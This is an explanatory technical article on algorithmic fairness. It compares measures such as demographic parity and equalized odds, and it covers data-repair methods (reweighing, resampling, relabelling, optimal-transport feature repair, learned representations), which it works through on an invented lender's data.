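# Fairness Interventions Before and During Training: What Data Repair and Constrained Learning Can Guarantee

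## The prediction problem, the two places to intervene, and what counts as a guarantee

Lenders, employers, universities and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, admission or release from custody. These models learn from records of past cases. Each record holds features of a person, such as income or credit history, and a label (Y), the recorded outcome or decision that the model learns to predict. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how the predictions differ between groups of people. The protected attribute (A) is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups across which predictions should be fair.

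*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) traces these questions to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers looked for discrimination in hiring and in standardised tests. They proposed many definitions of fairness and found that some of them conflict, but that work ended without a consensus. Methods for correcting classifiers, which are models that sort people into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", came much later. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports fewer than ten publications a year on such methods from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018.

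### How a model inherits a disparity

Training a classifier means searching for the rule that agrees best with the labels. If loan officers refused one group more often, the rule that best matches their decisions will usually refuse that group more often too. The training procedure cannot distinguish a refusal justified by low income from one caused by prejudice, because both are recorded as 0. The way people collect records adds further distortions. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) notes that data on software developers under-represent women and that records of drug arrests over-represent black Americans.

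Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the protected attribute before training. They do so because of redundant encodings, which are other features that can be used to predict the attribute. The standard example is neighbourhood, which correlates strongly with race in US cities. Banks once drew colour-coded maps of the areas where they would not lend, a practice known as redlining. Caton and Haas list other proxies that researchers have found, including occupation and working hours for gender. Deleting the attribute also leaves a lender that does not know who belongs to which group unable to measure a disparity or correct for it directly.

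### A lender with 1,000 past applicants

A hypothetical lender records each applicant's group, the officer's decision, and one feature, a credit band that is either high or low. The decision is the label Y, with Y = 1 for an approval and Y = 0 for a refusal.

| Group | Credit band | Approved | Refused | Total | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 324 | 96 | 420 | 77.1% |
| 1 | Low | 36 | 144 | 180 | 20.0% |
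| 1 | Both | 360 | 240 | 600 | 60.0% |
| 0 | High | 84 | 28 | 112 | 75.0% |
| 0 | Low | 36 | 252 | 288 | 12.5% |
| 0 | Both | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30.0% |

The most accurate rule based on group and band predicts, for each of the four combinations, whatever the officers did most often. In both groups, they approved most high-band applicants and refused most low-band applicants, so the rule is to approve the high band and refuse the low band. Its predictions differ from the officers' decisions for the 96 + 28 = 124 high-band applicants they refused and the 36 + 36 = 72 low-band applicants they approved, which makes 196 errors in 1,000, or 19.6%. Refusing everybody would give an error rate of 48%.

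This rule approves 420 of the 600 people in group 1 (70%) and 112 of the 400 in group 0 (28%). The gap is 42 points, compared with 30 in the officers' own decisions. The learner worked as designed, and the extra 12 points come from rounding. Officers approved roughly three quarters of the high band and a minority of the low band, whereas the rule approves everyone in the high band and no one in the low band. In group 1 this adds 96 approvals and removes 36, a net gain of 10 percentage points. Group 0 has far fewer people in the high band, so it gains only 28 approvals while losing 36, a net loss of 2 points.

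Deleting the protected attribute would change nothing here because the best rule never used it. The credit band already carries part of the same information. Guessing "group 1" for every high-band applicant and "group 0" for every low-band one would be right for 708 people in 1,000, compared with 600 for always guessing group 1. Checking accuracy by group would not show a problem for group 0 either, since the rule is wrong for 16% of group 0 and 22% of group 1.

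### Measures of fairness

Write Ŷ for the model's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 the favourable one. Demographic parity requires that the share of people who get the favourable prediction be the same in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' favourable-outcome rates, which is 42 percentage points under the lender's rule. The statistical rate is the lower of these rates divided by the higher, so 1 means parity. It is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 in the officers' decisions and 0.28/0.70 = 0.40 under the rule.

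The usual benchmark for this ratio comes from US employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. With group 1 at 70%, group 0 would need a rate of at least 56%, twice its current 28%. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. An employer can also defend a procedure that fails the test by showing that it validly predicts job performance.

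Lenders only ever borrowed the 0.8 rule from hiring, and its legal basis weakened in 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the US regulator of consumer finance, provides that the credit discrimination statute does not authorise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral policy with unequal effects. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing in a court challenge will run into January 2027. In June the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the hiring guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Supreme Court decisions that recognise disparate-impact claims in employment and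 housing still stand. Researchers use 0.8 as a convention regardless of its legal status.

Demographic parity constrains how many people in each group a model approves, but not which ones. In the loan data, a model could close the gap completely by approving all 280 members of group 0 whom the officers had refused and refusing all 120 whom they had approved, which would bring group 0's approval rate to 70%. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives similar examples, where the group totals match but the treatment of individuals is plainly unfair. Hardt and colleagues add a second objection, that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the label correlates with the group. A model that reproduced every decision of the loan officers would have a gap of 30 points.

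Their alternative compares people who share the same label. Equal opportunity requires equal rates of favourable prediction among people whose label is favourable:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

This is the true positive rate. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people with Y = 0, so false positive rates must also be equal. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions, but the lender's rule satisfies neither.

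| Rate under the lender's rule | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 420/600 = 70% | 112/400 = 28% | 42 |
| True positive rate | 324/360 = 90% | 84/120 = 70% | 20 |
| False positive rate | 96/240 = 40% | 28/280 = 10% | 30 |

The choice between these measures matters because no useful model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds on these records. Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. Group 1, with 60% favourable labels, then has an approval rate of 0.6t + 0.4f, and group 0, with 30%, has a rate of 0.3t + 0.7f. The difference is 0.3(t − f), which is zero only if t = f. In that case the model approves people whom the officers refused at the same rate as people whom they approved, so its predictions carry no information about the label. A useful model can satisfy demographic parity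 together with equal opportunity, because equal opportunity allows the false positive rates to differ.

The strength of the perfect-predictor argument depends on what the label records. Hardt and colleagues assume it records an outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, and it seems odd to call a model discriminatory for predicting that correctly. The invented lender's label instead records an officer's decision. A model that predicts those decisions perfectly also reproduces the officers' prejudices, and equal opportunity then protects only the people the officers approved. Demographic parity does not use the label, which is a weakness when the label is sound and an advantage when it is not.

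### Where to intervene

A developer can intervene at three points. Data repair, or pre-processing, changes the training records before learning, for instance by giving some of them more weight. Constrained training, or in-processing, builds a fairness condition into the optimisation that produces the model, without changing the records. Post-processing adjusts only the finished model's outputs, usually with a separate threshold for each group.

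Data repair, constrained training and post-processing differ in the access they need. Data repair requires control of the training set, but the repaired data can be used with any learning software without modifying the software. Constrained training requires an optimisation procedure that the developer can modify, which a commercial product may not allow, but Caton and Haas note that it is the only one of the three that optimises for fairness while the model is being fitted. Post-processing needs only the predictions and the protected attribute, so it works without access to the model's internals, but each person's group must be known when the decision is made. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 212 used constrained training, 123 data repair and 56 post-processing, with some combining several.

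### Four claims that go by the name of guarantee

Papers on all these methods offer guarantees of fairness, and the word covers claims of quite different strength:

1. The training data are fair.
2. The model is fair on the training sample.
3. The model is fair on new cases from the same population.
4. The model stays fair when the population, or the meaning of the label, changes.

Anyone can verify a claim about the training data by counting records. If a repair brought the lender's two groups to the same share of favourable labels, the label gap would be zero. Data repair is done in the hope that fairer data will give a fairer model, though Ntoutsi and colleagues describe many of the methods as heuristics whose impact is "not well controlled". The disparity in a model's predictions can differ from the disparity in the data it was fitted to. In the loan table, a 30-point gap in the labels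 became a 42-point gap in the predictions.

Fairness on the training sample is a property of the model itself. One can check it by running the model on its training records and comparing the groups, as in the table of rates above. Constrained training typically targets this kind of fairness directly, because the optimisation uses only the training sample.

What a lender actually cares about is the next applicant. The step from the sample to new cases needs a statistical argument, and its strength depends on how many people stand behind each rate. Treat the 1,000 applicants as a random sample from a large population, and suppose the lender had fixed its rule before seeing them. The standard error of the demographic parity gap is then

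√(0.70 × 0.30/600 + 0.28 × 0.72/400) ≈ 0.029,

so a 95% confidence interval for the gap in the population runs from about 36 to 48 points. The gap in true positive rates is harder to pin down, because only 120 people in group 0 have a favourable label. Its standard error is about 4.5 points and its interval runs from about 11 to 29. A lender that wanted to certify equal opportunity to within 2 or 3 points could not do so with these records. If it had also used them to choose the rule, the intervals would be too optimistic, slightly so for a rule with four cells and possibly by a lot for a flexible model with thousands of parameters.

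Theoretical results often set this problem aside. Hardt and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of prediction, group and label is known, because with two groups and two labels it consists of only eight numbers, which a reasonably balanced sample can estimate very accurately. This assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their optimality results describe a population, and a developer who has only a sample must also account for sampling error.

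Even a correct statement about the population holds only while the population stays the same. Suppose that next year 20% of group 0's applicants fall in the high band instead of 28%, with group 1 unchanged. The lender's rule and its errors on any given kind of applicant stay the same, but the demographic parity gap rises from 42 points to 50. A model that exactly met a limit on the gap for this year's applicants would exceed it on next year's, and more data from this year would not prevent that.

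The meaning of the label can also change. If the lender starts judging its model by whether borrowers repay, equal true positive rates measured against officers' approvals may not mean equal true positive rates among people who would repay. The lender cannot calculate the latter rates from its records alone, because most refused applicants never received a loan to repay. A guarantee that holds under such changes requires an assumption about what changed and how, which the training records alone cannot confirm.

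## Reweighting, resampling and relabelling past records

The simplest data repairs close the gap in the labels, which is 30 points in the loan data. Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe three in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. A developer can give some records more weight than others (reweighing), duplicate some and drop others (resampling), or change some labels (relabelling, which they call "massaging"). Reweighing and relabelling date back to 2009 conference papers.

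All three procedures approve the same proportion of each group without changing the total number of approvals. Kamiran and Calders keep the total fixed because favourable decisions often use limited resources, such as a bank's funds or university places.

### Reweighing

Reweighing compares the data with what they would look like if label and group were statistically independent. In the loan table, 60% of applicants belong to group 1, and the officers approved 48% of all applicants. Under independence, approved members of group 1 would make up 0.60 × 0.48 = 28.8% of the records. They actually make up 36%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.288/0.36 = 0.8. The general formula is

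W(a, y) = Pr(A = a) Pr(Y = y) / Pr(A = a, Y = y).

| Group | Label | Records | Expected under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | 360 | 288 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Refused | 240 | 312 | 1.3 |
| 0 | Approved | 120 | 192 | 1.6 |
| 0 | Refused | 280 | 208 | 0.743 |

The weight is the overall rate of a label divided by the rate of that label in the group. The officers approved 48% of all applicants but only 30% of group 0, so each approved applicant in group 0 gets a weight of 48/30 = 1.6.

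In the weighted data, group 1 has 288 approvals out of 600 and group 0 has 192 out of 400, which is 48% in both. The learner multiplies the penalty for each error by the example's weight. For group 0, the penalty for refusing someone the officers approved is now 1.6 instead of 1, and the penalty for approving someone they refused is 0.743. Reweighing is therefore a form of cost-sensitive classification, in which each training example has its own penalty for each possible error.

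The weights make label and group exactly independent in the lender's training data, but achieve nothing stronger. The credit band still carries information about the group, since the high band holds 64% of group 1's total weight and only 39% of group 0's. Label and group also remain dependent within a band. Among high-band applicants, the officers approved 77.1% of group 1 and 75.0% of group 0, but the weighted approval shares are 67.5% and 86.6%. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, concede that such repairs guarantee nothing about the disparity of the model trained afterwards. CDEI, a UK government body for data ethics, concluded from its own tests that reweighing does not correspond perfectly to any of the usual fairness measures.

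The independence follows from arithmetic and holds for any data set with records in all four cells. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, reweighed three standard data sets on income, reoffending and credit risk. Label gaps of 19.5, 13.5 and 7.5 points all fell to zero, while the number of favourable labels in each set stayed the same.

### Resampling

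When a learning procedure cannot use weights, the developer builds a new training set with the expected counts. In the loan data, this means removing 72 approved members of group 1 and 72 refused members of group 0, then adding 72 refused members of group 1 and 72 approved members of group 0.

Kamiran and Calders offer two ways of choosing the records. Uniform sampling draws at random, with replacement, within each cell. As a result, 192 draws from the 120 approved members of group 0 will miss about 24 of them on average, even though the cell is growing. Preferential sampling first trains an ordinary model, the ranker, to score each record's probability of approval. It then duplicates or removes the records closest to the decision boundary, on the assumption that prejudice is most likely to have changed the outcome in close cases.

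Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, derive this reasoning from a simple model of a prejudiced decision. The officer scores each applicant's merits objectively, adds a fixed amount b for the favoured group or subtracts it for the other, and then applies a threshold. This changes the decision only for applicants whose objective score lies within b of the threshold. The model is an assumption, but they cite experimental findings from social science that are consistent with it.

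### Relabelling

Relabelling uses the same kind of ranker but changes labels instead of counts:

1. Train the ranker on the original data.
2. List the refused members of the disadvantaged group from the highest score down, and the approved members of the favoured group from the lowest score up.
3. Change the first M people on the refused list to approved, and the first M on the approved list to refused.
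4. Train the final model on the altered data.

With n₀ and n₁ for the group sizes and n for their sum, each pair of flips narrows the gap by 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, which equals n/(n₀n₁). Closing the gap therefore takes

M = gap × n₀n₁/n = 0.30 × 400 × 600/1,000 = 72

pairs. The lender turns 72 refusals in group 0 into approvals and 72 approvals in group 1 into refusals, 144 changes in all. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slight gap in the opposite direction. They also show that no smaller number of changes will do, provided the total number of approvals stays fixed. A lender with money for 600 loans instead of 480 could close the gap with 120 changes, all of them refusals in group 0 turned into approvals.

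Suppose the ranker scores each applicant by the officers' approval rate for the applicant's group and band. The repaired data sets then differ quite a bit, although each has a 48% approval rate in both groups. Each entry gives approved records, then refused ones.

| Group and band | Original | Reweighing | Preferential sampling | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 324 / 96 | 259.2 / 124.8 | 288 / 168 | 288 / 132 |
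| 1, low | 36 / 144 | 28.8 / 187.2 | 0 / 144 | 0 / 180 |
| 0, high | 84 / 28 | 134.4 / 20.8 | 120 / 0 | 112 / 0 |
| 0, low | 36 / 252 | 57.6 / 187.2 | 72 / 208 | 80 / 208 |

Relabelling begins with the 28 high-band members of group 0 whom the officers refused. It needs 44 more, but the ranker gives all 252 refused low-band members the same score, 12.5%, so the lender has to pick 44 of them arbitrarily. That score is far from the boundary. Richer features would give a finer ranking, but they wouldn't change M, the number of refusals to relabel, which depends only on the gap and the group sizes. If there are too few close cases to make up M, the procedure relabels clear ones too.

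### Does relabelling falsify the records?

A lender can leave the official records unchanged and train on an altered copy, but the model still learns from 144 decisions that no officer made. Kamiran and Calders themselves call relabelling "rather intrusive" and present reweighing as the less intrusive alternative. In defence of relabelling, they argue that it alters as few labels as possible, and only those that may be wrong because of discrimination. They also test every model on unaltered records.

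The claim about wrong labels is hard to defend for the loan data. If the officers had treated group 0 exactly as they treated group 1 within each credit band, they would have approved 24 more of its members, but relabelling promotes 72. The other 48 promotions make sense only if the credit band is itself suspect, for instance because earlier discrimination lowered some people's credit scores, and the records don't show whether it is. According to the Alan Turing Institute, one limitation of relabelling is that a developer needs ground truth or expert knowledge to tell a biased label from a genuine outcome. When Kamiran and Calders evaluate models, they refuse to assume which labels are wrong because any such assumption would favour the methods built on it, yet relabelling builds such an assumption into the training data.

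Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that data repair should preserve the part of the gap between groups that a legitimate attribute explains. In their example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university that admits 20% of applicants to medicine and 40% to computer science, regardless of sex. More women choose medicine, so the university admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women. Ordinary relabelling would flip 60 pairs of labels and so introduce unequal treatment. Their "local massaging" instead relabels within each programme, moving both groups' admission rates to the average of the two.

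If the lender accepts the credit band as a legitimate explanation, the same calculation attributes about 25 of the 30 points to the band. Removing the other 5 takes roughly 12 promotions and 11 demotions instead of 72 of each. The number of changes therefore depends almost entirely on whether the credit band counts as legitimate, which Žliobaitė and colleagues leave to the law or to experts in the field.

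### What the procedures need

Each of these repairs requires every past applicant's group, but the finished model can score new applicants without knowing theirs. Kamiran and Calders designed them this way because a model that uses the protected attribute to make decisions may offset one form of discrimination with another, which the lender may have to defend in court.

Holding the sensitive attribute for training can raise legal questions. In 2020, before the EU adopted its AI Act, Ntoutsi and colleagues found no general EU rule on modifying training data. But data protection law requires a legal basis for modifying personal data, and it often requires explicit consent for using sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. The researchers suggested that an exception for substantial public interest might cover removing bias.

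Reweighing also needs a learner that accepts weights. Any method that counts records can add up their weights instead, and any method that minimises a sum of errors over records can weight each error. Resampling is the fallback for other learners.

The last requirement is enough records in every combination of group and label. Suppose the officers had approved only 4 of group 0's 400 applicants, with group 1 unchanged. Each of those four would get a weight of 36.4, compared with 48.4 if there were three approvals and 29.2 if there were five. If one of the four were in the low band, the weighted data would contain about 36 approved low-band applicants because of a single decision.

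Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for how much information is lost when weights are uneven. They divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights to get the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative. For the actual loan table this is 911 out of 1,000, a small loss. With only four approvals in group 0, it drops to about 161. Capping the largest weights makes the fit more stable but leaves part of the gap in place. If a cell is empty, the weight formula divides by zero, and reweighting cannot help because there are no records to weight.

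Resampling has the same weakness, since copying a record adds no information about anyone else. It can also cause overfitting, where the model learns quirks of particular records that will not recur in new cases. Developers often stop a decision tree from singling out individuals by requiring, say, at least five records at the end of each branch, but five copies of one applicant satisfy that rule. If the lender resamples before setting aside test data, copies of the same applicant can end up in both the training and test data, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy. Kamiran and Calders avoid this by splitting the data first and repairing only the training part.

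SMOTE, a popular alternative to copying described by Hort and colleagues, generates synthetic records similar to real ones. This avoids exact duplicates, but the model then learns partly from synthetic applicants, who are still based on a handful of real cases.

### Repairing one attribute can worsen another

Kamiran and Calders illustrate their methods with ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women, so changing one label in each group closes the gap between the sexes. The ranker selects a native woman to change from rejected to accepted and a non-native man to change from accepted to rejected. Before the repair, the employer had accepted five of the six native applicants and one of the four non-native ones. The repaired data show all six native applicants accepted and no non-native ones, which widens the ethnicity gap from 58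 percentage points to 100. Reweighing the original ten records by sex instead widens the ethnicity gap to 70 points.

Ten invented records are little evidence of how often this happens, but Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that a repair for gender may introduce discrimination by age. A developer can guard against this problem by defining the groups by sex and ethnicity together, though each cell then contains fewer records. In the example, this produces eight cells, two of them empty because the employer rejected no native men and accepted no non-native women.

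## Transforming the features so that they no longer reveal the group

Reweighing and relabelling don't change the credit band, so a model can still infer a good deal about an applicant's group from it. Other data repairs keep the labels and change the features until they carry no information about the group.

These methods rely on the fact that if the transformed features X̃ have the same distribution in both groups, then so does g(X̃) for any function g. A model that uses only X̃ is such a function, so it approves both groups at the same rate, whoever trained it and for whatever purpose. A data owner could therefore transform the records once and give them to many lenders without inspecting their models. The argument doesn't depend on the labels, so the officers' 30-point gap can stay in the training data without causing a gap in the predictions.

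### Equal ranks, equal values

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) transforms one numerical feature at a time. The method finds each person's rank within their own group, then replaces their value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution. The new value is x̃ = F_C⁻¹(F_a(x)), where F_a(x) is the share of group a at or below x, and F_C⁻¹ gives the value at each rank in the common distribution.

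Their illustration uses invented test scores. The women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and the men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so the repair changes both scores to 625. Both groups then have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. The repair keeps the order within each group, so a model can still prefer stronger candidates to weaker ones.

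At each rank, the value in the common distribution is the median of the groups' values. This minimises the sum of the earthmover distances from the groups to the common distribution. The earthmover distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. With two groups, using the midpoint as the median is a convention, because any value between the two groups' values gives the same minimum. For example, moving the woman and the man to any common value between 500 and 750 requires a total movement of 250 points.

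Because full repair can reduce accuracy, Feldman and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The partly repaired value is (1 − λ) times the original plus λ times the fully repaired one. At λ = 0.5, the woman's value becomes 687.5 and the man's becomes 562.5. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) proves that the earthmover distance remaining between the groups is proportional to 1 − λ.

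However, a smaller distance does not necessarily make the group harder to guess. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample in which the two groups' values lie in separate ranges. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 5 and 6 and the other's between −6 and −5. Partial repair moves the two ranges towards each other, but they do not overlap until λ passes 10/11, or about 0.91, so up to that point a model can still identify everyone's group.

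An alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. Any model that uses only the resulting values has a demographic parity gap of at most 1 − λ.

How much the full repair reduces accuracy depends heavily on the data. Feldman and colleagues tested it on the Adult data, 48,842 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on 1,000 German credit records. They measured accuracy separately for each of the two labels and averaged the results, so random guessing scores 50%. With sex as the protected attribute, the score on Adult fell from about 74% to 72%. With age as the protected attribute, the score on the German data fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than random guessing.

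### Moving both groups the shortest total distance

Ranks only make sense for one feature at a time, because there is no natural order on combinations of income, age and debt. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. They look for the target distribution ν that minimises

π₀W₂²(μ₀, ν) + π₁W₂²(μ₁, ν).

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' feature distributions, π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that records must move to turn one distribution into the other. The minimiser is called the Wasserstein barycentre. For a single feature, the barycentre's value at each rank is the average of the two groups' values at that rank, weighted by group size.

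To apply this to the loan data, we code the low band as 0 and the high band as 1, and break ties at random. The bottom 30% of each group are in the low band and the top 28% of each are in the high band. The 42% in between are in the low band in group 0 and the high band in group 1. The barycentre gives all of them the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which creates a new middle band. It holds 168 members of group 0, who move up by 0.6, and 252 members of group 1, who move down by 0.4. The total squared movement is 168 × 0.36 + 252 × 0.16 = 100.8. It would be 168 if we instead moved the 168 members of group 0 to the high band and left group 1 unchanged.

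The smaller group moves further under these weights. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) instead uses the halfway point, where both groups have the same expected squared movement. On the loan data, this raises the total only slightly, to 105.

With several features, a linear programme pairs records from one group with records from the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The repair then moves both records in each pair to a point between them. If the groups differ in size, some records have several partners. Averaging over the partners gives each person one repaired record, but leaves the two groups' distributions slightly different. Splitting each record into weighted copies, one per partner, makes the distributions identical, but the lender then has several versions of the same applicant's record, and a model may approve some and refuse others.

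Del Barrio and colleagues compared these options on five numerical features of the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gave the following results.

| Repair | Statistical rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 21.3% |
| Jointly, averaging over partners | 0.94 | 21.8% |
| Jointly, splitting records | 1.00 | 20.8% |

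The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of the repaired rates, so the test cannot reliably distinguish 0.94 from 1. Random forests, which are more flexible, lost more accuracy. Their error rose from 16.8% to 20.5% even with split records.

The method also limits the loss of accuracy. Let K be the fastest rate at which the probability of a favourable label changes as the features change. The lowest achievable error then rises by at most 2√2·K times the square root of the quantity that the barycentre minimises. The barycentre therefore minimises this bound, but not necessarily the error itself, and del Barrio and colleagues present the bound only as guidance. For the loan data, K is 0.625 and the bound is 56 percentage points. The best rule on the three-band data approves the top two bands and has an error of 32.2%, so the actual rise is 12.6 points.

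### Learned representations

Both repairs above keep the original features and change their values. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace the features with new ones. They place a small number of prototypes, or typical points, among the data and describe each person by the probability of belonging to each prototype, with nearer prototypes more likely. Training adjusts the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

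1. the differences between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype;
2. the error in reconstructing a person's original features from the prototypes;
3. the error in predicting the label.

They imagine an impartial party building the representation and a vendor training models on it. In one test they learned a representation for predicting income on the Adult data, then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a model trained on the original features, and the gap between the sexes was more than 97% smaller.

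Training equalises only the average probability of each prototype across the groups, which does not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose there are two prototypes and every member of group 1 has a probability of 0.5 for the first. In group 0, half the members have 0.9 and half have 0.1. The averages match, but a vendor who approves everyone above 0.6 approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Zemel and colleagues prove that the groups have equal average scores when the scores are linear in these probabilities, but the proof does not cover decisions made by applying a threshold to those scores. This disparity does not arise if the vendor receives only one prototype for each person, drawn at random according to the probabilities.

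Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, use neural networks instead of prototypes. They train an encoder network to transform the features and an adversary network to predict the group from the result. The encoder learns to keep information useful for predicting the label or reconstructing the features, while making the group as hard as possible for the adversary to predict.

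For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the sum of its accuracies on the two groups, minus 1. Guessing group 1 for every high-band applicant and group 0 for every low-band one gives 0.70 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.42, which equals the 42-point gap of the lender's rule. The two are equal because any classifier's decisions, when turned into guesses about the group, score exactly the classifier's demographic parity gap. Therefore, no classifier that uses the representation can have a gap larger than the best possible adversary's score.

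Training finds a good adversary but perhaps not the best one, so a vendor with a stronger model may find information that the adversary missed. Madras and colleagues tested transfer on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age as the protected attribute. They trained a representation for equalized odds, then used it to predict claims for ten medical conditions. On average, violations of equalized odds were about 20% smaller than for models trained on the original data. This reduction was larger than with the alternatives they tried, but most of the disparity remained.

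### Repairing the credit band

Suppose the lender wants to keep two bands. It picks 128 of the 288 low-band members of group 0 at random and moves them to the high band, which now holds 240 of the group's 400 members. On average, the officers had approved 16 of the 128. A model that sees only the repaired band still does best by approving the high band, where the officers approved 424 of 660 people, and refusing the low band, where they approved 56 of 340.

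If the lender transforms new applicants the same way, this rule approves 60% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. The gap falls from 42 points to 10. The error, measured against the officers' decisions, rises to 29.2%, because each move adds 0.75 errors on average. Moving 168 people closes the gap.

| Members of group 0 moved | Approval rate, group 0 | Gap in points | True positive rate, group 0 | False positive rate, group 0 | Error, both groups |
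|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 42 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| 128 | 60% | 10 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| 168 | 70% | 0 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 32.2% |

Group 1 keeps its true positive rate of 90% and its false positive rate of 40% throughout. The repair brings the true positive rates closer together, but it also raises group 0's false positive rate from well below group 1's to well above it, so feature repair does not guarantee equalized odds.

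Under the lottery, two applicants from group 0 with identical records can get different decisions. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) notes that transport-based repair can require such randomisation. Finer features, such as an exact credit score, would produce fewer ties and so require less randomisation.

### What the argument assumes

Any model's predictions will be independent of the group if the model uses only transformed features, the repair makes all of those features jointly independent of the group, that independence holds in the population, and future records pass through the same transformation.

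Repairing the features can widen the gap if the model also uses the group as an input. In the loan data, after the lender has moved 128 people, the high band contains 240 members of group 0, and the officers had refused 140 of them. The most accurate rule based on group and repaired band therefore refuses everyone in group 0, and the gap rises to 70 points. An unrepaired feature that is a proxy for the group can have a similar effect. Feldman and colleagues had to drop unordered categories from their data because they have no ranks to repair.

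Joint repair matters because a combination of features can identify the group even when no single feature does. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half of each group has high savings. In group 1, the people with high incomes also have high savings, while in group 0, the people with high incomes have low savings. Income and savings together then identify the group perfectly. Repairing each feature separately by rank would not change this pattern.

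The lender also estimates the transformation from a sample. Moving 168 people closes the gap exactly among the 1,000 past applicants, but the 95% margin of error for the gap in the population is about 4 points in either direction. With many features, the lender has to estimate a joint distribution, which takes far more data than estimating two proportions.

### Repairing the records of new applicants

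Developers can easily forget to transform future records. Suppose the lender moves the 128 people in the training data, trains its model and then applies it to new applicants with their original bands. The model approves the high band and refuses the low band, as it did before the repair. It approves 70% of group 1 and 28% of group 0, so the gap returns to 42 points and the error to 19.6%. A check on the repaired training data would still show a gap of 10 points.

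To avoid this, the lender must give each new low-band applicant from group 0 a 128/288 chance, or 4 in 9, of moving to the high band. That requires knowing the applicant's group when making the decision, which the law may restrict. Reweighing and relabelling do not require this. If a lender that could not ask for the group ran the same lottery for every low-band applicant, the gap would fall only to 23 points and the error would rise to 34.0%. Some learned representations need the group too. Madras and colleagues gave it to their encoder, and Zemel and colleagues let the distance to each prototype depend on it.

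The experiment by del Barrio and colleagues shows that repairing only new records can be enough to equalize a model's rates of positive predictions across groups. They trained their models on the original Adult data and repaired only the test records. The statistical rate still rose to 1, because each model received inputs with the same distribution for both sexes.

Transport-based repair also has trouble with new records, because its pairing covers only people in the sample. A lender could recompute the pairing whenever someone applies, but this is slow. In *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) instead extend the pairing to a smooth map that covers new values and preserves a multidimensional version of rank order. They assume that the applicant's group is known and that the population has not changed.

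Neural networks can also provide a reusable map. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) trains one network to move records step by step from any group to a barycentre with any chosen weights, so changing the weights does not require retraining. Montesuma tests the method on four applications, including algorithmic fairness. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes moving features and labels together, whereas earlier barycentre repairs moved only the features.

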